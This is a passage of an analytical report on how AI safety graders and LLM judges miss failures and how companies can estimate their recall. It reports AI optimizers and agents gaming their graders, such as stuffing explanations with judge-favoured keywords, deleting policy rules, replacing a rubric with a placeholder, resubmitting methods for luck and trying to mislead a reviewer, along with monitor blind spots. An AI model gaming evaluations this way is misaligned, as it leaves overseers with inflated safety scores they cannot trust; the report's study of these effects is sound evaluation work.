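The HarmBench classifier's results changed the most. It missed six of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 as stories, so its recall fell from 88% to 64%. If one candidate tended to fail in a narrative style and another in the original style, the first would get 27% fewer flags for the same number of failures. It could fail up to 37% more often and still get fewer flags. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by much less, from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms on stories.

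Style did not affect every grader. LLaMA Guard 3 missed no more harmful responses in any of the new styles than in the original. WildGuard missed five more of the 50 harmful responses when they were written as stories, an increase of 10 percentage points that could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that style alone can greatly change some graders' recall, but a company can't use it to estimate the size of the effect for a different grader.

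Apologies have a similar effect on some graders. Models often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so a grader may come to associate an apology with a safe answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 graders and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In one test, the grader compared a response with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer, and most other graders also tended to favor it. Command R favored the original by 49 percentage points, and Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

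A comparison of near-identical texts exaggerates the problem, because the grader has little else to compare. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, comparing responses from two different models after adding an apology to every response from one of them. The apologies changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 graders. Wording the same content at greater length changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points for every grader. The graders that agreed most with people were not always the ones least affected by apologies, so high agreement with human labels did not rule the problem out.

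These tests measured which response a grader preferred, so they do not give miss rates. But they matter for models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose flagged failures in *CAREBench* mostly began by declining the request. A grader that gave too much weight to the opening would undercount that model's failures compared with those of a model that simply complied. *CAREBench* accounts for this by setting its failure threshold so that declining and then helping counts as a failure. It sets both the threshold and the weights of its three graders to match human labels.

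Most of the graders in the two 2025 papers are now old, and newer ones seem to be less sensitive to surface wording. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often judges changed their decisions when the text became more informal or its punctuation changed. A Llama model changed about 12% of its decisions when the text was informal, while a GPT model changed about 2% under each type of change on its own. Newer or larger judges tended to be more stable. These judges were choosing between answer options rather than looking for failures, so the results are only indirect evidence that current graders would also do better on the tests with stories and apologies.

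### Graders from the candidate's own family

Developers often grade a model with the same model or a closely related one. If the grader is lenient towards related models, it will miss more of their failures, and a company comparing models from several developers will tend to pick one that resembles its grader.

Early studies of this leniency had trouble separating it from justified preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right. Graders of any family can also favour stronger models. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of mathematical answers were biased towards models that performed better overall, and suggested that such models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. If that also holds for rare failures, graders would catch a smaller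 share of the better candidates' failures. Comparing failure counts would then exaggerate those candidates' lead, but would not necessarily reverse the ranking.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using tasks that a program can check. Twelve models wrote responses to instructions such as "no commas" and solved programming problems, and the same models then judged whether each response met each requirement. Pombal and colleagues used the program's verdicts to count how often a judge passed a requirement that the response had failed, which this report calls the judge's miss rate. They divided each judge's miss rate on its own responses by its miss rate on responses from models in other families, so a ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient towards itself.

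On the programming problems, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models, and 0.83 for the largest Qwen model, which is too close to 1 to show a difference. On the simpler instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and most of the differences from 1 could be due to chance.

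The mistakes that a good coding model still makes may be harder for any judge to spot, which would raise the ratio without favouritism. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within groups of responses that the 12 judges had found about equally hard. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it was zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of GPT-5's result. One plausible reason for the rest is that a model misinterprets a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it.

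How much a ratio of 20 changes a failure count depends on how many of other models' failures the judge misses. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the programming requirements, so it probably missed few of other models' failures. If it missed 1% of those (an invented figure), it would miss 20% of its own. Its recall would be 99% on other models and 80% on itself, so it would flag 19% fewer failures in its own work than in an equally faulty competitor's. A judge that missed 40% of other models' failures and 60% of its own would have a ratio of only 1.5, but it would flag 33% fewer failures in its own work.

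Pombal and colleagues also had the models judge medical conversations, where no program can check the answer. They used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. After adjusting for each model's general strictness, GPT-5 overscored its own responses by about four points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model by nearly 11. The Llama models and Claude Haiku graded their own responses more strictly than those of other models. Leniency was stronger for criteria that describe something a response should *not* do, and rubrics for counting failures consist largely of such criteria.

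The leniency extends to a model's relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of responses, and no judge saw its own output. They held the responses fixed and changed the judge. If *P*(*j*, *c*) is the average support that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c*, their measure for family *f* is

*P*(*f*, *f*) − the average of *P*(*j*, *f*) over the other three judge families.

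The measure was positive for all four families, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, mostly measured which family wrote better responses. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, although the corrected figure was 7.6 points for both. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and the average probability they assigned per token (a word or part of a word) was roughly twice as high. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. This suggests that familiar-sounding text is a large part of the explanation, but does not prove that familiarity is the cause.

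Awuni and colleagues used models from 2024, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in models from mid-2026. In that study, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers almost one place higher than the other judges did, although the panel as a whole also ranked them first.

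The answers given to the judges did not name the models that wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues added the names, the average gap shrank slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Hiding the names therefore does not prevent the gap, probably because the judges respond to style or to shared standards for a good answer.

Since the 2025 papers, researchers have become better at separating favouritism from quality, and they still find favouritism in newer models. How much it matters for rare failures is less certain. Ansari and colleagues compared each judge with other AI judges, not with doctors, and a difference in rank does not show how many dangerous answers a judge would miss. Pombal and colleagues came closest to counting misses, but their judges differed so much that no single correction for model family would suit all of them.

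### How accuracy varied in a human-labelled audit

Studies of a single cause do not show how much recall varies across real candidates, which can differ in several ways at once. Measuring that requires applying the same grader to several models and checking its verdicts against trusted labels. Chen and colleagues found that sensitivity and specificity varied substantially across the judges and pairs of models they tested. Fiedler warns that the assumptions behind a correction for judge error may not hold equally well for every model in a comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of this kind for safety graders, with human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests.

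The responses came from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave them 100 harmful requests, either directly or with one of four published methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful. They then compared four safety graders with these labels on 2,746 of the responses. Half the responses in this subset were harmful for each combination of model and method.

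On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, and the hardest method to judge for one model could be among the easier ones for another.

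The gap between 45% and 58% is imprecise because the subset has about 137 responses per combination of model and method, which gives each figure a margin of error of around eight points. Accuracy also counts both misses and false alarms. When half the responses are harmful, it is the average of recall and the share of harmless responses that the grader passes, or (*r* + 1 − *f*)/2. A difference of 13 points could therefore mean that recall differs by 26 points between the two models, or that recall is the same and only the false-alarm rate differs.

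The near-chance accuracy needs a more important qualification. Another grader, StrongREJECT, had already screened the responses, and people labelled only those that it had flagged. The researchers did this because most responses were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. Of the labelled responses, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were not, which is 22% and 78%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round. But it also says that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5, in which case no more than 60% can be harmful.)

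The screening removed the easy cases. At least one grader had misjudged every harmless response that remained, so it is not surprising that others did too. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and another grader judges about 55% of those and about 99% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy would be about 55% on the labelled sample but about 95% on all 10,000 responses. Some of the disagreement may also come from definitions, because the labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked.

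The screening also kept any harmful response that StrongREJECT missed from reaching a labeller. These failures matter most for the selection effect, and without them the audit cannot measure StrongREJECT's recall. For the other four graders, it can measure recall only on failures that StrongREJECT caught, which are probably easier to catch than the rest. If one of the four models often failed in a way that StrongREJECT could not detect, the audit would not reveal that the model's failure count was too low.

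## How repeated search against a grader differs from a single choice

In the comparisons so far, the candidates existed before anyone graded them, so the grader could not affect which candidates were compared. But developers often look at the scores, write new prompts or try new training data, grade the results and repeat the process. They now give much of this work to AI agents.

A company that chooses once from a fixed list may pick a candidate whose failures the grader happens to miss, but the choice doesn't change the candidates. If the company instead revises them after seeing their scores, each round builds on whatever the grader rewarded in the last, which can include failing in ways the grader overlooks. Revision can therefore create candidates on which the grader's recall is lower than on any in the original list. The pressure towards such failures is greatest when a company trains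 a model directly on the grader's verdicts, because the training algorithm adjusts the model many times towards whatever gets fewer flags, and nobody checks whether each change makes sense.

Training a model on an automatic score can keep raising the score after quality has peaked and begun to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports this pattern in experiments that used a larger reference model, in place of human judges, to measure quality.

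### How missed failures build up over several rounds

The simple model used earlier also shows what revision adds. With σ_p = 0.3 and σ_r = 0.4, the winner of 16 candidates has 0.73 times the typical failure rate, and the grader's recall on it is 0.57 times the typical recall. Suppose the company then writes 16 variations on that winner, keeps the one the grader scores best, and repeats the process once. In each round, the variations differ from the previous winner as much as the first 16 candidates differed from a typical one. The table compares these three rounds, which use 48 candidates in total, with grading 48 unrelated candidates and choosing once, for which *m* is about 2.23. All figures are multiples of the typical candidate's.

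| Search | Flagged rate | True failure rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from 48 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Three rounds of 16 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Repeated revision finds a much safer candidate than a single choice does for the same amount of grading, because improvements accumulate. However, losses in the grader's recall, the share of failures it catches, also accumulate. A grader that caught 60% of a typical candidate's failures would catch only about 11% of the final winner's. A company that assumed that recall had stayed at 60% would report a 93% reduction in failures when the true reduction was 62%.

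In this model, lower recall accounts for 64% of the gap on a log scale in every round. The share would grow if real improvements ran out before misleading ones. If σ_p fell to 0.1 in a later round and σ_r stayed at 0.4, lower recall would account for 94% of that round's apparent gain. The share could also grow if the optimizer read the grader's explanations and aimed its revisions at them. If revisions instead fixed real problems without changing the style or mix of the remaining failures, σ_r would stay small and most of the gain would be real.

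### What passing an imperfect test tells a company

A test with many errors can still be very informative if developers use it only to choose. Suppose a company has many ideas for training a safe model, and 10% of them produce a good one. Its test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten good ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 bad ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%. In odds,

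odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Now suppose the company penalizes models during training for failing the test, and a small change can turn a bad model that fails into a bad model that passes. Training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. On this argument, developers should use a misalignment test only to choose between finished models, not to train them.

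The argument applies most clearly to a company that draws models at random until one passes. Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so their search is between random drawing and training. The 50% figure also depends on optimistic assumptions. If only 1% of models are good, and good models pass twice as often as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

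Another objection is that a company's ideas may succeed or fail together, because the same people had them or because they share an assumption. In the extreme case, the models are either all good or all bad, with a 10% chance that they are good. If the first model passes, that chance rises to 50%. But each earlier failure divides the odds by nine, so the chance is only 10% if the second model is the first to pass, and about 1% if it is the third. A company that ignored the earlier failures would still put the chance at 50%. This objection applies more to prompts and checkpoints for a single model, which have a lot in common, than to models built in very different ways.

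Critics of the advice never to train on a test point out that the same equation holds after training, but that training can change both terms on its right-hand side. Suppose training on the test raised the share of good models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, so that good and bad models passed equally often. A passing model would then be good 60% of the time, compared with 50% from choosing alone. If training raised the share only to 20%, the company would have done better to keep the test out of training. Choosing alone may be too expensive, however, because only 18% of models pass in the original example, so the company must expect to train five or six before one does. The critics suggest using a good test on experimental runs, to learn which training ideas work.

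Both sides can be right about different cases, because the answer depends on how much the search improves the candidates and how much it weakens the test, and counting failures can't separate these two effects.

### Telling similar candidates apart

Even a single choice requires the grader to distinguish between particular candidates, which can be much harder than telling good work from bad in general. The judge Landesberg studied picked the best of four responses 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice, and obtained only 21% of the possible improvement.

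Most of the judge's agreement with the reference labels came from detecting which prompts lead to better responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Detecting these differences does not help to choose between four responses to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so at least two responses nearly always tied for the highest score.

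The judge obtained 61% of the possible improvement when Landesberg showed it two responses at once and asked which was better, compared with 21% when it scored the responses in the same pairs separately. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the task easier, and the benefit of direct comparison was less consistent when the judge chose among four responses.

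Landesberg deliberately left repeated optimization out of the study. But a loop that revises one prompt produces candidates that closely resemble each other, so the judge will probably rank them less accurately than its overall agreement with people suggests.

### An optimizer that learned the judge's favourite words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search that found a weakness in its grader without any help. Wahi ran automated loops in which one model rewrote the instructions of a contract-review agent. In some tests, the agent had to decide whether a clause broke a policy, quote the relevant text and explain its decision. A judge model then compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer.

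The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the instructions so that the agent began every explanation with a standard passage full of these words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Someone who saw only the pass rate could not tell this from a real improvement.

The exact figures deserve little weight because each came from a single run, all the models belonged to one family, and the suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases. The 23.1% and 80.0% figures also probably describe different sets of explanations. With fewer than 20 cases, only 3 out of 13 rounds to 23.1%, and no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%.

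It is also unclear how many bad explanations the new wording concealed. Wahi found that the same kind of judge sometimes failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the new passes may therefore be correct explanations that the judge would have wrongly failed without the keywords. The agent's unchanged precision is evidence that the agent had not improved, but it does not show the judge's recall before or after the search.

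In other loops, existing bugs that would have produced a wrong number in a single comparison led to changes in the prompts. In one, a software bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output and substituted a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's own ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system accepted the broken prompt.

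Many revisions were harmless or useful. On the largest suite, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases visible to the optimizer and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden cases. The optimizer had therefore not simply memorized the visible cases. But the same judge graded both groups, so wording the judge favored would have raised both pass rates.

### Gains that other judges confirmed

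The best evidence that searching against a judge can produce real improvement comes from tasks with known answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a judge model compares the outputs of two prompts and picks a winner. The system writes new prompts by varying the one that is currently winning. The judge has no access to the correct answers during the search.

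Wu and colleagues tested the system on 16 reasoning tasks and scored the winning prompts with an answer key. Among the methods that did not use labels, the system had the highest accuracy on 13 tasks. On one set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 77% with no added prompt to 94% with the winning prompt. On two tasks, though, the winning prompt did slightly worse than no added prompt.

The result depended on the judge's ability. When two prompts gave different answers to a geometry question, the Llama 3.3 judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time. On that task, using correct labels instead of the judge's preferences to choose the final prompt raised accuracy by another 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct answer 87% of the time, and using it as the judge led to better prompts.

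For open questions, Llama 3.3 both guided the search and graded the results, so the search could have favored prompts whose answers Llama 3.3 in particular scores highly. To check this, Wu and colleagues had models from other families score existing answers from ten of their system's prompts and ten prompts from a rival optimizer called SPO. Their system led by 0.18 points on a five-point scale with Llama 3.3 as the judge, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

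The lead was therefore not just a quirk of the Llama judge. But SPO also searches with an AI judge. If both systems had learned to raise such judges' scores without improving the answers, the effect would cancel out in a comparison between them, and the check did not include unoptimized prompts. The human evidence is small. Ten volunteers compared the two systems' answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored them differently, and on average 87% of the volunteers preferred the answer with the higher Llama score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a style that the judge scores highly.

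In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary prompt. Using questions from Swiss law exams, they revised the prompt for four models over six rounds, with written feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored the results on 2,541 other questions. The table gives the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

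| Model answering | Lenient feedback, lenient score | Lenient feedback, strict score | Strict feedback, strict score | Strict feedback, lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

All eight sets of instructions also improved their scores under the judge that had not guided the search. Those written with strict feedback kept about three quarters of their gain on average under the lenient judge. Those written with lenient feedback did better on average under the strict judge than under the lenient one, and for three of the four models they also beat the instructions written with strict feedback.

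Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge penalized answers for including things they should have left out, and the optimizer responded with narrow prohibitions, some tied to particular exam questions. The lenient judge pointed out missing material, and the optimizer wrote general advice about structuring a legal analysis. When they combined feedback from both judges, which they tried with one model, the score rose by less than one point under the lenient judge and fell by 0.8 under the strict one.

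The study doesn't show that a company should count failures with a lenient grader, because it measured exam scores, not missed failures, and a lenient grader may miss more of them. The two judges could also share a weakness. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found better legal reasoning, but every improved answer was also longer than the original. Because people checked so few answers, and those were chosen for their large gains, the study can't determine whether scores rose because the legal reasoning improved or because both judges gave higher scores to more detailed answers.

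*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a study of an AI research assistant, also found that the gain on unseen tasks remained when a judge from a different model family did the scoring. The unseen tasks also exposed prompts into which the optimizer had copied answers word for word.

### Automated researchers and a test they did not optimize

In the largest of these searches, described earlier, AI agents invented training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected 1,601 methods for ten kinds of failure. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They shared a leaderboard and could copy and extend each other's code, so good scores shaped what they tried next.

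The agents trained small models, but not on the graders' verdicts. A monitor read each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or a larger model's output. The agents knew which benchmarks counted and saw the scores, but not the test questions. They therefore learned less about the graders than Wahi's optimizer, which worked from a diagnosis of individual failed cases and their verdicts.

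Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. From the leading methods for each kind of failure, they chose the one that did best on a hidden benchmark. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, the auditing tool that scores simulated conversations. Because no Petri score had influenced the choice, the search could not have favoured methods that exploited Petri's errors. The chosen methods reduced the unwanted behaviour for almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

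Testing on several benchmarks showed that gains on one largely failed to carry over to others. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another. In a larger test, three teams each optimized a different benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not optimized was close to zero. These results could come from the choice of questions as much as from errors in grading, but either way, a company that saw only the optimized benchmark would be misled.

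Chen and colleagues also used Petri to check methods from different parts of the leaderboard. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, a difference that chance could explain. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all the improvement Petri detected had appeared by the middle of the leaderboard. One explanation is that the later gains were specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have been nearly as safe as they could get, or that returns were diminishing steadily. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

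Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A separate monitor read the record of every attempt, and Chen and colleagues excluded 39 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Of these, 26 were such resubmissions, ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one group. Only one excluded method, a lucky repeat of one that already worked well, reached the top three of its leaderboard.

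The 2.4% figure also comes from an automated grader. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious record in full, which should keep false alarms low, but Chen and colleagues do not report the monitor's recall. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The checks on the benchmark graders were also modest. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. Even if all 25 responses had been failures, a grader that missed 5% of failures would have had a 28% chance of grading every one correctly. When they replaced a benchmark's original judge with a stronger model, they checked that the new judge reproduced the original judge's grades, which would include that judge's misses. In the Petri tests of the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6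 both led the conversations and scored them, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for its recall.

### Searches that optimized the audit itself

In later runs, Chen and colleagues made Petri's scores the target. Twelve agents worked on improving GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, each group for a week, with ten kinds of failure scored together. In a third run, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Petri can score all ten kinds of failure from the same conversations, which is much faster than running 30 to 50 benchmarks on each new version.

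Using Petri scores during the search makes the results more exposed to Petri's blind spots. Suppose a model still misleads people after training on a set of examples, but now in a way that the Petri judge misses. In the main study, the judge's error would not help that training method during the search, because other tests decided which methods survived. In the later runs, the method would get a better score, rise up the leaderboard and become the starting point for further attempts. The final Petri score would then contain the same error.

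Chen and colleagues anticipated several shortcuts and added checks for them. They rejected versions that produced nonsense, got significantly worse on any of the ten failures, showed more awareness of being tested, or refused more harmless requests. On GLM-4-32B, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed the refusal check. Without the checks, the winner would have been a version that scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. On Qwen2.5-72B, all 12 rejected versions that outscored the winner also failed the refusal check.

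A model that refuses everything gives fewer harmful answers, so refusing more is not a blind spot of the kind described above. But it shows how easily a long search finds behavior that the main score doesn't account for. Both winners also barely passed the refusal check. On GLM-4-32B, the winner's rating for excessive refusal was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and it passed only because the lower end of its confidence interval just reached the limit.

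A check of this kind works only for shortcuts somebody has thought of. Petri's judge also scored refusals and awareness of testing from the same conversations, so if it misread one, both the main score and the checks could be affected. The rule against nonsense was safer in this respect because it counted words instead of using a judge.

In the third run, the best version of the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint reached a Petri score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent had tried more than 50 solutions against the Petri audit. If Anthropic's own training did not optimize the same audit, the comparison favours the agent, and part of its progress may be specific to Petri.

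## How to estimate the share of failures a grader misses

A company needs to know the grader's recall on the winner to judge how far to trust the winner's low count. Reading the flagged transcripts measures only precision. In the example of the four models, staff would have confirmed the same 60 failures among B's flags whether B had no other failures (100% recall) or 5,940 others (1% recall).

A monitoring system at OpenAI shows people only the interactions that look problematic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic.

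Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually do a biopsy only when a screening test is abnormal, so they rarely find out whether patients with a normal test have the disease. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this correction with an invented screening programme of 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

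Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 with normal ones. The correction scales each group up to its full size, which gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the normal ones (400 × 5/40). The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

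*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is still unbiased if the test result alone determines which cases get checked. The correction for sensitivity requires checking at least some negative results, so it could not be applied to the safety audit in which people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

### Why the audit must cover the winner

A sample of unflagged transcripts from all four models together would measure the grader's overall recall, which is 75%, rather than its recall on each model. If the company applied this figure to B's 60 flags, it would estimate 80 failures when there are 120. For C, it would estimate 96 when there are 80. B would still rank first, because dividing every count by the same recall doesn't change their order.

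A grader's average recall will usually be higher than its recall on the winning candidate, because selection favours candidates whose failures the grader tends to miss. In the earlier model, with 16 candidates and σ_r = 0.4, a grader with a typical recall of 60% would catch only about 34% of the winner's failures.

Pooling also wastes reading time in this example. B has 60 of the 97 misses but only a quarter of the unflagged transcripts, so an unflagged transcript drawn from B is about 2.5 times as likely to be a miss as one drawn from the pool.

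### How many transcripts people must read

If a share *m* of the unflagged transcripts are misses, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *m*)^*n*. B has 60 misses among 99,940 unflagged transcripts, so *m* is about 0.0006. Staff would need about 17 hours to read a random sample of 1,000 at one minute each, and they would have a 55% chance of finding no misses.

Finding none still puts a limit on *m*. The usual 95% limit is the value at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

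(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 readings without a miss, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which allows 300 misses among B's unflagged transcripts. The company would then know only that recall is between 17% (60/360) and 100%.

A single best estimate would be worse than the range. The true recall is 50%, but staff have about a 55% chance of finding no misses, which would give an estimate of 100%. They have about a 33% chance of finding one, which would stand for about 100 misses and give an estimate of 38%, and about a 10% chance of finding two, which would give 23%. The closest estimate to the true recall that 1,000 readings can produce is 38%.

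Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, finding one cancer instead of two after normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

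Staff would have to read about 5,000 of B's unflagged transcripts, which would take 83 hours, to expect to find three misses. If they found exactly three, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 12 to 175 misses, and recall could be from 26% to 83%. They would have to read more than 40,000 transcripts to find 25 of the 60 misses.

The required sample grows further if the people reading also miss failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, people who catch 80% of flaws must check about 75 transcripts without finding one, and an AI scanner that catches 50% must check about 120. These figures match the rule of three when the flaw rate is multiplied by the share of flaws the reader catches, since 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75 and 3/(0.05 × 0.5) = 120. To rule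 out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, people who catch 80% of failures would have to read 3,750 transcripts without finding one.

Published audits are often too small to measure failures this rare. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a human review of answers that AI judges had passed could show only that the rate of missed errors was at most about 10%. At that rate, B could have nearly 10,000 misses. *FACTWASH* (2026), which describes a tool for catching AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, gives no detection rate for the notes that AI systems save to memory, because the failure was too rare there to measure one.

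### The elusion test

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's request, and software often searches millions of emails to find them. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) defines elusion as the share of excluded documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this share from a random sample of the excluded documents.

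Low elusion is easy to mistake for high recall. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion of only 1%. B's elusion is 0.06%, and a grader that flagged none of B's transcripts would still have an elusion of only 0.12%. To get recall, the company has to multiply elusion *e* by the number of unflagged transcripts *N*, and compare the result with the number of confirmed failures *F*:

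recall = *F* / (*F* + *e*·*N*).

AI researchers sometimes confuse elusion with the false negative rate. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people read 361 AI agents' posts that a classifier had not flagged and found six that revealed information about the agent's owner. The paper reports this 1.7% as the false negative rate, but it is the elusion. Suppose the classifier had flagged 1,000 of 10,000 posts (an invented figure) and 77% of the flags were correct, as in the paper. It would have caught 770 disclosures and missed about 150 among the other 9,000 posts, so its false negative rate would be 16%.

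An elusion sample is more informative about recall when the search has already found many relevant items. In an example from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 excluded ones. The whole excluded set could contain 60 to 810 relevant documents, but the search had already found about 4,000, so its recall is between 83% and 99%. If the company found three misses in a sample of 1,078 transcripts, it would estimate 278 misses among all B's unflagged transcripts. With only 60 confirmed failures, the estimated recall would be 18%.

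The elusion test also leaves out relevant documents that a person read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody reads the other four million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, which gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that 10% of those marked relevant are not, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. Correcting for these errors gives a recall of 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

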